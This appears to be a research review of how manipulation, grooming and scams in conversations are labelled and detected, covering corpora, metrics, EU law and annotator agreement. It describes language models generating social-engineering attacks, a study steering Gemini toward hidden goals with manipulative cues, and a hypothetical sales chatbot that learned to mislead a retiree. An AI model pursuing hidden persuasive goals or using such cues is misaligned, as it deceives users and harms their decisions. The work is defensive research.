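With beta at 1, precision and recall count equally, and the result is the common F1 score. With beta at 0.5, the formula becomes 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall). According to Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012), in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, the organisers chose 0.5 to save the time of the police officer who has to check each name.

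Peersman and colleagues' entry shows the effect of the weighting. They flagged 170 users as predators, and 152 of them were, for a precision of 89% and a recall of 60%. Their F0.5 was 0.81. A system with 60% precision and 89% recall would have the same F1, 0.72, but an F0.5 of only 0.64.

The winners, Esaú Villatoro-Tello and colleagues from Mexico, scored 0.9346. By the formula, a score that high requires a precision of at least 92% and a recall of at least 74%, so they wrongly flagged at most about 22 innocent users out of some 218,000. That is a false-positive rate of at most about one in 10,000, compared with around 40% for the tactic detectors tested on film and courtroom dialogue.

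Much of this gap probably reflects the data. The winners first discarded 90% of the conversations, including those with a single participant and those in which users wrote fewer than six messages each. Parapar and colleagues doubt that these rules would work on other data. Predators and harmless users also came from different websites. The Perverted Justice portion of the test data had only 440 users, 254 of them predators, so a program that recognised the source of a chat would then mainly have had to tell the predator from the decoy.

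Peersman and colleagues had trouble telling predators from decoys. Decoys picked up the predators' vocabulary when they replied, and the program sometimes flagged both. Since no conversation in the training data had two predators, the team added a rule for choosing between the pair. With the rule, false alarms on their validation data fell from 10 to 3, and the program still caught 51 of 60 predators.

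They also disputed the choice of F0.5. In their view, a system should shrink the pool of suspects while keeping nearly all the predators in it, and people should review those who remain. One of their classifiers reduced more than 32,000 users to 149 and missed four of the 60 predators. Its precision was 38%, which would give it a low F0.5 score, but an officer could read 149 files. Which measure is better depends on how many files the police can check and what happens to a suspect in the meantime.

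### Social engineering in professional chat

A social engineer who chats with a target usually wants a particular piece of information. This makes the attacker's purpose easier to detect, because someone who wants a password eventually has to ask for it or trick the target into revealing it. In 2021, Nikolaos Tsinganos and Ioannis Mavridis published an annotated corpus of chat-based attacks by human attackers. They divided the information attackers seek into personal details, information about computer systems and information about the organisation.

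Tsinganos and colleagues then built several recognition systems. One, from 2022, adapted the language model BERT to recognise an attacker's persistence early in a chat. Another tracked the state of the dialogue. Their 2024 system, CSE-ARS, has five deep-learning models, each designed to detect a different factor that enables an attack. It combines their outputs at the end, a design called late fusion.

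These systems were designed for human attackers. *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks written by language models. Its corpus, SEConvo, has 1,400 conversations that GPT-4 Turbo generated in the style of LinkedIn messages, in which a stranger offers an academic collaboration, research funding, press coverage or a job. One model wrote both sides of 840 conversations, and two copies each wrote one side of the other 560. About half are malicious, meaning that the stranger seeks sensitive information for an illegitimate purpose. Benign conversations can also contain requests for information, so a request alone doesn't determine the label.

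Three annotators read each of 400 conversations and judged whether the intent was malicious. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.63, rising to 0.89 on the conversations that all three found clear. The instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo mostly matched the majority verdict, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign) of 0.91. Some of the mismatches may be attacks too polite for people to notice, which are the cases purpose labels should capture. Others may be conversations in which the model failed to act on a malicious instruction, and the text alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

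Ai and colleagues' detector, ConvoSentinel, works from single messages up to the whole conversation:

1. A small language model, Flan-T5, checks each message from the person who started the chat and flags any request for sensitive information.
2. The program takes each flagged message together with the messages just before it, to form a three-turn snippet.
3. It searches a database of labelled snippets for the three most similar ones and shows them as examples to Llama-2-7B, which judges whether the new snippet is malicious.
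4. A language model reads the whole conversation along with these findings and gives the final verdict.

The first step works well, with a macro F1 of 0.89. On 360 test conversations, the full pipeline with GPT-4 Turbo in the last step scored 0.80, slightly more than the 0.78 for GPT-4 Turbo alone with two worked examples. On recruitment messages, however, the pipeline scored 0.75 and GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 0.89. The pipeline's clearer advantage is cost, because it used 61.5% fewer prompt tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The last step did not help when the weaker Llama-2-7B performed it. The pipeline then scored 0.73, compared with 0.75 when that step was skipped and a conversation was called malicious if more than 20% of its flagged snippets looked malicious.

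Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, argue that looking for requests misses the start of many attacks, when the attacker is only building trust. In their simulator, SE-VSim, one language model plays a recruiter, journalist or funding agency and another plays the target. The prompt describes the target's personality using the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The simulator produced 1,350 conversations, 900 of them malicious. The benign ones use the same roles without the malicious goal, which makes them useful hard negatives. The labels come from the prompts, and no human checked whether the attacker followed them.

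Attacks on highly agreeable targets succeeded most consistently, which fits earlier research on people. However, a model told to be agreeable may comply more readily, so the match is weak evidence that real victims behave this way. Kumarage and colleagues built on this finding to develop SE-OmniGuard, a proof of concept that combines information about the user's personality with the attacker's strategies and the information exchanged so far. This could allow earlier warnings for users inclined to trust strangers, but the operator would need a personality profile of every user it protects, which is sensitive information.

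### Scam calls and scam chats

Recordings of telephone fraud are private, and transcripts lose the tone of voice. To address both problems, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAntiFraud-28k*, transcribed and anonymised real recordings of fraudulent and ordinary calls, then had a speech program read the transcripts aloud in new voices. They also used a language model to write similar calls, and simulated others by having one model play the caller and another the person called, while a third supervised. The corpus has 28,511 pairs of audio and text. In the public release, the re-voiced real calls appear only in the test set.

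Qwen2-Audio, an open audio model, distinguished fraud from ordinary calls with a weighted F1 of 58.5% before training on the corpus and 84.8% afterwards. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026) then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to reach 90.2%. A version for live calls scored 88.9% and needed on average 9 seconds of a 48-second call.

Nine seconds is little more than one turn of speech. Either the fraud is already detectable in the openings of these calls, or the model has learned some peculiarity of how the researchers produced them. SAFE-QAQ is already used on more than 70,000 calls a day. If nearly all of those are honest, each percentage point in its false-positive rate means about 700 false alarms a day. That rate can't be calculated from the weighted F1 on the benchmark.

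Other recent scam corpora are smaller and mostly synthetic. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) uses 1,115 customer-service conversations that a security company generated from real fraud investigations. Every turn is labelled with both a tactic and a type of scam, so the corpus combines the two approaches. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) covers text-message scams against people aged 65 to 85. An audit led its makers to relabel 1,594 of the 3,201 conversations. The changes probably concerned how the conversations ended, since all of them simulate scams. If so, the researchers still had to judge outcomes even though they knew the attacker's purpose.

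| Corpus | Source of the text | Size | Share malicious | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN-2012 | Sting operations, Omegle, IRC | 222,000 chat segments | 2.6% of segments, 0.1% of users | Winner's F0.5: 0.93 |
| SEConvo | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,400 conversations | 51% | ConvoSentinel's macro F1: 0.80 |
| SE-VSim | Two language models | 1,350 conversations | 67% | Agreeable targets most consistently deceived |
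| TeleAntiFraud-28k | Re-voiced real calls and synthetic calls | 28,511 audio-text pairs | Mix of fraud and ordinary calls | SAFE-QAQ's weighted F1: 90% |
| PreScam | Victims' reports, restructured by language models | 11,573 conversations | 100% | Best model ranks turns by closeness to the payment request with an AUC of 83% |
| Smishing dataset | Synthetic | 3,201 conversations | 100% | Half relabelled after an audit |

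*AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking.*

### When an alarm is justified

A groomer's first message may be a greeting, and a scammer may spend weeks chatting about food and family. If the label covers the whole conversation, all of these messages count as manipulative. A detector that flags the greeting is then scored as correct if the speaker turns out to be a predator, even though nothing had yet happened to justify the alarm. A conversation label can also hide a detector's failure to find the harmful messages. The team that won PAN-2012 by identifying predators scored 0.0002 out of 1 at finding their incriminating lines. The best score for finding those lines was 0.48, measured by F3, which favours recall.

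Waiting for the whole conversation would avoid premature alarms, but the warning might come after the harm. Vogt and colleagues therefore proposed scoring detectors of grooming on both accuracy and speed. The detector reads a chat message by message and may raise one alarm, after which it stops. It can never declare a chat safe while messages are still arriving, because a patient groomer could then simply wait. An alarm at message *l* incurs a penalty that rises from 0 towards 1:

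penalty(*l*) = 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1))) − 1

The constant *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. Vogt and colleagues chose about 0.0123, so the penalty reaches 0.5 at message 90, when a typical chat in their data contained about 20 grooming messages. An alarm at message 18 receives a penalty of 0.10. The detector's speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it catches, and the final score, latency-weighted F1, is F1 × speed.

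Vogt and colleagues needed complete chats to use this measure, but PAN-2012 had split its chats into segments. They built a new dataset, PANC, from 497 full Perverted Justice chats, averaging about 2,000 messages each, and harmless segments from PAN-2012. Just under 10% of its segments are grooming. Their detector classifies a sliding window of 50 messages and raises the alarm when enough of the last ten windows look suspicious. Raising the number required, a second threshold they call skepticism, improves precision but lowers recall and delays the alarm. The best version, built on BERT, had a median delay of 18 messages, an F1 of 0.89 and a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81. The F1 was measured on short segments and the speed on full chats, so the combined score doesn't describe performance on any one set of conversations. They did not consider the detector ready for use because an alert might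 bring in the police, a risk that also applies to proposals to scan private messages for grooming.

The formula still gives full credit for an alarm at the first message. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used labels for individual turns to make the test stricter. Earlier annotators had marked which turns exchanged personal information, which groomed the victim (for instance, by introducing sexual topics), and which tried to arrange a meeting. An and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if it comes on a grooming turn or an attempt to meet.

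In a retest on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones, the BERT detector flagged every grooming chat. Its precision was 21.5% by the old standard and 4.7% by the new one, which implies that only about 15 of its 69 alarms in grooming chats came on a turn labelled as risky. The new standard may be too strict for this detector, which reads 50 messages at a time and could be reacting to a risky line a few turns earlier. Still, the result shows that a good early-warning score may depend heavily on alarms raised on innocent turns.

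Turn labels also improve training. An and colleagues trained the same model twice, once with every turn in a grooming chat labelled risky and once with each turn labelled separately. Both versions caught all the grooming chats. By the old standard, the first had a precision of 1% because it flagged more than half of the harmless chats, while the second reached 63% and flagged about one in 300. Their final system, SCoRL, adds a reward for alarms that are both early and well placed. This raised precision from 20% to 47.5% by the new standard but lowered it from 63% to 55% by the old one.

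This answers the objection but reintroduces judgements about wording. Although the conviction establishes that the conversation is grooming, annotators must still read the text to decide which turns are dangerous. They had done so for only 77 grooming chats in the training data.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) introduces a benchmark that handles timing differently. It contains 128 scams, 110 of them real, and 150 harmless conversations. The benchmark cuts each scam off just before the fraud succeeds, so a detector can't rely on the victim's later distress to recognise it. Any correct alarm therefore comes before the fraud succeeds, though it may come only shortly before.

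Sun and colleagues use PreScam to measure how early a detector can warn of a scam. At each turn, the detector estimates how close the scammer is to the final stage, such as asking for payment. The researchers set every detector's threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate, then count how many turns before the final stage the first alarm comes. BERT was best at ranking turns by danger but gave only 1.5 turns' notice, less than the 1.76 from a trivial program that looked only at the turn number. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the most notice, 2.03 turns, although it was the worst at ranking, which suggests that a detector can score well on this measure by being quick to raise the alarm. Every conversation in PreScam is a scam, so the false positives are early turns of real scams. An operator would still have to measure how often the same threshold flags harmless conversations.

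## The case for labelling the effect on the person

Suppose a chatbot persuades a retired teacher to move their savings into a risky fund. Everything it says is true, but it quotes only the fund's best years and leaves out the fees. It doesn't guilt-trip the teacher or invent a deadline. Nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone; the chatbot learned to do this from training that rewarded sales. Labels for tactics or for the speaker's purpose would probably miss this conversation, even though the teacher would have refused to move the money had they known about the fees.

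Some researchers therefore want the label to record whether a conversation led someone to believe or do something they would reject on reflection. On this view, tactics and purposes are only proxies for that effect. A guilt trip does little damage if the listener laughs it off, and someone can lose their savings because of a selective account that matches no known tactic. Proxies also need to be checked against the outcome. If people who hear appeals to fear are no more likely to act against their own interests, reviewers are wasting their time on conversations flagged for fear.

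### Changed minds and donations

Two older corpora of persuasion use outcomes as labels. The first comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, give their reasons in at least 500 characters and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds reply to the successful argument with the Greek letter delta and explain why it worked. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected 20,626 discussions from the forum's first years and set aside 2,263 of them for testing. The label comes from the person whose mind changed and identifies the argument that changed it. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that an observer cannot directly tell which arguments persuaded someone unless that person says so.

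About 70% of the busier discussions ended without a delta. On posts that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but almost nobody succeeded after five rounds.

Tan and colleagues studied wording by pairing each winning argument with a losing one that replied to the same post and used similar vocabulary. The winners tended to be longer and calmer, contain more links, and share fewer content words with the original post. A model based only on the word overlap between the argument and the original post picked the winner in 65.1% of the test pairs, compared with 59.6% for a model based only on the argument's words and 50% for guessing. These are correlations, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes people to change their minds.

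The second corpus, PersuasionForGood, records an action, donating to charity. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers for 1,017 conversations in which one tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Both then entered a donation privately, and 54% of the people who had been asked to give did so. The researchers labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations with ten strategies, including emotional appeals, personal stories and starting with a small request. Of these ten, only practical information about how to donate predicted donations overall. Even this information may not have caused the donations, because people who already intend to give are more likely to ask how.

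Neither corpus labels who was manipulated. A poster who awards a delta to a well-evidenced argument has responded to rational persuasion, and a donor who checked the charity's website first probably has too. Many deltas may even mark the opposite of manipulation, since the poster has thought about the change and endorsed it in writing. Those deltas would be useful hard negatives, because they are examples of successful influence that the person stands by. To label manipulation by its effect, researchers would also need to know whether the person would reject the change on reflection.

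A newer corpus from the same forum omits the outcome. *SAD* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labels 392,822 dialogues from ChangeMyView with five argument strategies, such as analogy and example. Its measure of persuasiveness was trained on likes, which show what readers approved of, not whether the poster's mind changed.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

To find out whether a conversation changed people, researchers need to compare them with similar people who didn't have it. Akbulut and colleagues, most at Google DeepMind, did this for Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About two-thirds of participants then chatted with the model for at least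 five turns, and the rest turned over information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. They could make a commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and they could donate their bonus payment to a campaign, stake it on their investment or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious.

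The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for police use of facial recognition. With explicit steering, its instructions told it to pursue the goal using particular manipulative cues. With non-explicit steering, they didn't mention the cues and told it not to deceive the participant or invent facts. There were eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
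- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around them, such as the news media

A language model was used to check the public policy conversations for these cues. It had proved reliable on clear cases but much less so on borderline ones. It flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% of those with non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common.

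The rates were more than twice as high, at 64.5% and 22.3%, when another language model played the participant. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences between real and simulated participants, though they were also able to prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved. A model instructed only to help the simulated participant decide still produced cues in 1.9% of replies. Developers who use simulated dialogues to estimate how often a detector will find these cues could therefore get estimates that are far too high.

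The table shows how many participants moved towards the side that the cards or the model favoured, and how many acted.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Strengthened their opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
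| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Strengthened their opinion | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Strengthened their opinion | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

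*Percentages calculated from the study's counts, with the three countries combined. "Switched sides" covers participants who began on the other side. "Strengthened" covers those who began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half of the remaining distance.*

The chatbot had its largest effect in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who switched sides. Its effect on public policy opinions was smaller. In health, it beat the cards on only one measure, switching sides, and only with explicit steering. With non-explicit steering, it strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards looked like reviews from other users and were more persuasive than those in the other experiments. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful. Actions changed less than opinions, with reliable increases only in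 signing petitions and staking bonus money.

### More cues, but not more changed minds

In public policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted manipulative cues, the cues were more than three times as common with explicit steering as without it. This made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes. The two kinds of steering differed by about three percentage points at most, which chance could easily produce. Explicit steering was more effective on one measure in finance and on both measures of opinion in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict how often it succeeds in influencing people.

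Results also varied by cue. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These results reflect a correction the researchers made after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

These results count against using tactic labels as a measure of danger. A perfect cue detector would flag over three times as many replies with explicit steering, although about the same proportion of people changed their minds. An alarm for appeals to fear would, if anything, flag conversations in which the participant held firm. To rank alarms by likely effect, an operator would need to give the cues different weights, and this study provides only a rough guide to the weights. The correlations don't show that appeals to fear backfire,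 because the model may have used these appeals when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

The study doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective, either. Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because the conversations contained ordinary arguments as well as manipulative cues, and either could have changed someone's mind. They also took their final measurements before telling participants about the experiment, so the results don't show how many people would have kept their new opinion after learning that the chatbot had a hidden goal. Asking them again at that point would have come closer to measuring what people reject on reflection.

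### Attempts that fail

A defender of tactic labels can accept these results and reply that manipulation is wrong even when it doesn't work. Akbulut and colleagues support this reply by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, which disregards their right to think a decision through. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is against the person's interests. If a caller pretends to be from a pensioner's bank and the pensioner hangs up, the call causes process harm but no outcome harm.

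The pensioner may not have been harmed, since their reasoning worked well. But the bank would still want to know about the call, because the same caller will probably try someone else. Developers have a similar reason to look for attempts at manipulation, because they can observe how a model behaves before release, when it hasn't yet affected any customers.

The reply justifies labelling attempts, but some attempts are still more serious than others. A reviewer with time to read only fifty transcripts would want to start with the ones where someone is likely to get hurt. Recording the attempt and the effect separately in a corpus would help developers learn which attempts are likely to hurt someone.

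### Significant harm in EU law

Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a manipulative technique is not enough for a ban. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
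3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition. The test draws on all three views of what a label should record, because it requires a technique and either an aim or an effect, and adds a threshold of harm.

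The chatbot that sold the risky fund might meet these conditions. The guidelines count misleading information as deceptive if it deceives people, whether or not anyone intends harm. They also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. According to the law firm Freshfields, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The teacher's case would probably depend on how much they lost and whether they would have bought the fund anyway.

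In other respects the ban is narrow. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the guidelines give the severity of the fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companion apps designed to be engaging among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. The Act's *Recital 29* adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

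EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Some newer EU measures rely more on what an inspector can observe directly. A ban that took effect on 2 December covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) has no separate test of significant harm. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports a plan to blacklist ten manipulative design practices. A blacklist is closer to labelling tactics because it lists the practices in advance.

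A detector trained to find violations of Article 5 would need examples of significant harm, and researchers can't ethically create them. Akbulut and colleagues limited their experiments to small stakes for this reason. Developers would have to collect real cases after the harm had occurred, or ask annotators to judge whether harm was likely.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript seldom shows what the person did after the conversation. In PersuasionForGood, 236 people in the labelled conversations agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. An annotator with only the transcripts would have wrongly recorded a successful outcome for more than a third of the 236. The researchers could see the actual donations because they ran the payment system. A chatbot's operator usually can't see whether a user went on to sell shares, leave a partner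 or stop taking medicine.

Annotators can't identify the cause of an outcome just by seeing the outcome. In the finance experiments, 65% of the people who began on the other side switched after talking to the explicitly steered chatbot, but so did 35% of those who only read the cards. If the groups were otherwise alike, about half of those who switched after the chat might have switched after only reading the cards. The comparison shows that the chatbot had an effect on the group, but annotators can't use it to decide which individual conversations to label.

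The effect also depends on who reads the messages. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and public policy, for instance, but fewer of them strengthened their opinions. The same text could mislead one person and not another, so it would need two different labels. A detector given only the text could at best estimate how likely it is to mislead people in general.

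Developers who want to measure effects in real use therefore look for traces of them later in the conversation. In a study of disempowerment among users of its Claude chatbot, for example, Anthropic looked for users who acted on the chatbot's advice and then expressed regret. Regret is closer to the effect on the person than any tactic is, because it shows the person rejecting an earlier decision on reflection. But it is an unreliable sign. People also regret following honest advice that turns out badly, and many who regret a decision never return to the chat to say so. Others never discover that they were misled. The teacher may blame the market for the loss and thank the chatbot for its help, and a detector trained on regret would then learn to classify the conversation as harmless.

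## Whether annotators agree on what is manipulative

Labels for tactics, purposes and effects all depend on annotators' judgment. When two annotators label the same conversation differently, the developer has to decide how to interpret the difference.

The traditional view treats disagreement between annotators as noise. On this view, each conversation has one correct label, an annotator who gives another has made a mistake, and a majority vote cancels most of the mistakes. Sheshanarayana and colleagues took this approach with LegalCon, trying to include only courtroom dialogues on which most annotators agreed. The rival view, perspectivism, holds that a split vote may accurately record a disputed case. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexism in Arabic, traces this view to Aroyo and Welty, who argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the text. It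 also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about what a sentence implies persisted as they collected more ratings.

Disagreements about what is manipulative seem likely to reflect real differences in perspective, since philosophers haven't settled on a definition. But votes can also split because a tired annotator misread a line, and a developer who treats that as a difference in perspective trains the detector on errors. If the developer instead settles a real dispute by majority vote, the operator won't know that, say, two reviewers in five would reject the alarm.

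### Events and judgements

In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked annotators several questions about the same texts, which shows where the annotators disagree. A language model wrote 1,021 short texts in Polish, nearly all about someone trying to influence a young person. Of these, 621 are dialogues and the rest are single messages or short narratives. Annotators edited 563 of the texts to make them more realistic.

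Five people from a pool of 25 then labelled each text: a teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. They chose from a list of 20 techniques and answered questions about the influence, the intention behind it and the target's response. The labels cover social influence, which is broader than manipulation, so the list includes humour and gratitude as well as guilt and fear.

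| Question | Agreement | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target comply? | 0.914 | 603 |
| How strongly did the target resist? | 0.680 | 730 |
| How clearly is influence present? | 0.414 | 1,021 |
| How open is the intention? | 0.303 | 991 |
| How serious could the consequences be? | 0.143 | 980 |
| Which techniques appear? | 0.359 | 1,021 |

*Kappa for the first five rows. The four questions with five-point scales use a weighted version that penalises large gaps more than small ones. The last row is Jaccard similarity: the number of techniques both annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose.*

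In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously if he wears ripped jeans to school. The teenage annotator thought the consequences of giving in could be significant, while the communication expert thought them moderate. The teenager chose four techniques and the expert three, with two in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.4). A comment explains that the expert's third choice, "everyone knows it", refers to Kuba's own defence that everyone wears such jeans, so the annotators disagreed partly about whose influence to label.

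Annotators tend to agree about events more than about judgements. If the text shows Kuba changing his trousers, nearly all of them will report that he did. They are less likely to agree on how much his mother's remarks might hurt him, because they have to predict the reaction of a fictional person. Resistance falls between the two, because the target's objections are in the text but annotators have to judge how strong they are.

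Szczęsny and colleagues calculated the 0.914 without the 2,032 "hard to assess" answers that annotators gave when asked about compliance, about 45% of all their answers to that question. Many of the texts are single messages with no reply, so annotators could not tell whether the person complied. The figure also doesn't help much with labelling effects on the person, because judging whether someone would reject a change on reflection is probably more like answering the question about consequences.

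Other subjects show a similar pattern. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants in cars, annotators agreed closely on whether the assistant used the right honorifics but less well on whether it steered the conversation sensibly. *CEI* (2026) asked people to interpret indirect remarks, which manipulators often rely on. Kappa was 0.22 for passive aggression and 0.06 for deflection, and all three annotators agreed on only 43 of 300 scenarios. The near-perfect agreement on companion apps' replies to goodbyes also fits the pattern, because a narrow question about visible wording requires less judgement.

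### The same annotators four weeks later

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 annotators over four weeks. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers.

The annotators became more confident and faster, going from 6.6 minutes per text to 5.9, but their agreement with one another barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of techniques went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that chance could explain. Agreement was higher among the psychologists and communication experts, and rose a little, from 0.383 to 0.405. Among the teenagers, parents and teachers, it stayed at about 0.29.

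Annotators often disagreed with their own earlier answers. The average alpha between an annotator's first and second answers was 0.442, and even the experts reached only 0.514. On average, annotators kept 65% of their technique labels, ranging from 75% for "show disappointment" to 41% for "liking". Much of the disagreement between people therefore also appears within one person, where a difference in perspective can't explain it.

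Some of the changes may have been improvements. Annotators often replaced "liking" with "labeling", a more specific technique, and Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing competence. They also gave DeepSeek-V3.2 thirty labelled examples and tested it on the main set of texts. Its Jaccard similarity to the majority labels was 0.521 with the early examples and 0.536 with the late ones. This small gain is consistent with better labelling.

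*ARGUS* (2026) provides opposing evidence. Its annotators decided whether comments in online arguments told a story, and reached a kappa of only 0.40. Yet their ranking by strictness stayed the same throughout the dataset, with a rank correlation of 1. This suggests that each annotator had a stable personal threshold, though a perfect rank correlation can easily occur by chance if there are few annotators.

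Both sides are partly right, and a vote count can't show which explanation fits a given conversation. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) also warns that variation can come from misreading as well as from valid differences in interpretation, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assign it to either category in advance. Asking the same people twice, as Markiewicz and colleagues did, is one of the few ways to tell the two apart, but it makes labelling more expensive.

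### How Google DeepMind checked its judge

Akbulut and colleagues also checked the language model that counted manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's experiments against human judgement. They first tested it on clear examples of replies with and without each of the eight cues, labelled by two to five outside experts. The model classified 94.8% of them correctly, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%. If these figures pool all the cues, they imply a false-positive rate of between 4% and 5%, even on clear cases.

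The researchers then built a harder set, with no obvious negatives, from up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. The updated judge matched the human labels 57.3% of the time, and its precision was 69.9%.

Domain experts also labelled a small number of replies from the harder set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046, no better than chance, between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues infer that the judge's labels reflect a more stable, if conservative, concept of the cues than the laypeople's do. The figures support this only weakly, because the experts hardly agreed with the judge, and with so few replies even the order of the two figures is uncertain.

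The harder set is more relevant to anyone running a monitor, because reviewers see only the conversations that the detector flags. The great majority of harmless conversations, such as requests for a recipe, score low and are never reviewed. The flagged conversations include some real manipulation and, when manipulation is rare, often many more harmless conversations that resemble it. Akbulut and colleagues also built their harder set from conversations that a judge had flagged. A monitor that is 95% accurate on clear cases can therefore send its reviewers conversations on which experts, laypeople and the monitor all disagree.

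The queue of flagged replies could be worse in real use than in the harder set. Many of the replies in the researchers' data came from models instructed to persuade, so flagged replies there should contain real cues more often than flagged replies in ordinary traffic.

### Kappa when manipulation is rare

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 dialogues from ordinary traffic. Both mark the same 5 as manipulative and the same 980 as harmless. The first alone marks another 8 as manipulative, and the second alone marks another 7. They agree on 985 dialogues, or 98.5%.

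The first annotator has marked 13 dialogues and the second 12, so chance agreement is 0.013 × 0.012 + 0.987 × 0.988, or about 97.5%, and kappa is

(0.985 − 0.9753) / (1 − 0.9753) ≈ 0.39

If the same 15 disagreements had occurred in a set that was half manipulative, kappa would be 0.97. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with discovering such paradoxes, in which high agreement comes with a low kappa. The low kappa is informative here, although some researchers conclude that kappa is unfair to annotators who deal with rare events. At least one annotator saw manipulation in 20 dialogues, and they agreed on only 5 of those. The raw percentage obscures this because it also counts the 980 dialogues in which no annotator saw manipulation.

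Kappa can fall below zero even when annotators agree on almost every dialogue. If two annotators each marked 5 of 1,000 dialogues as manipulative and none overlapped, they would agree on 99% of the set, but kappa would be about −0.005. *Exposía* (2026), which assessed academic writing, found negative agreement of this kind for criteria that raters seldom applied.

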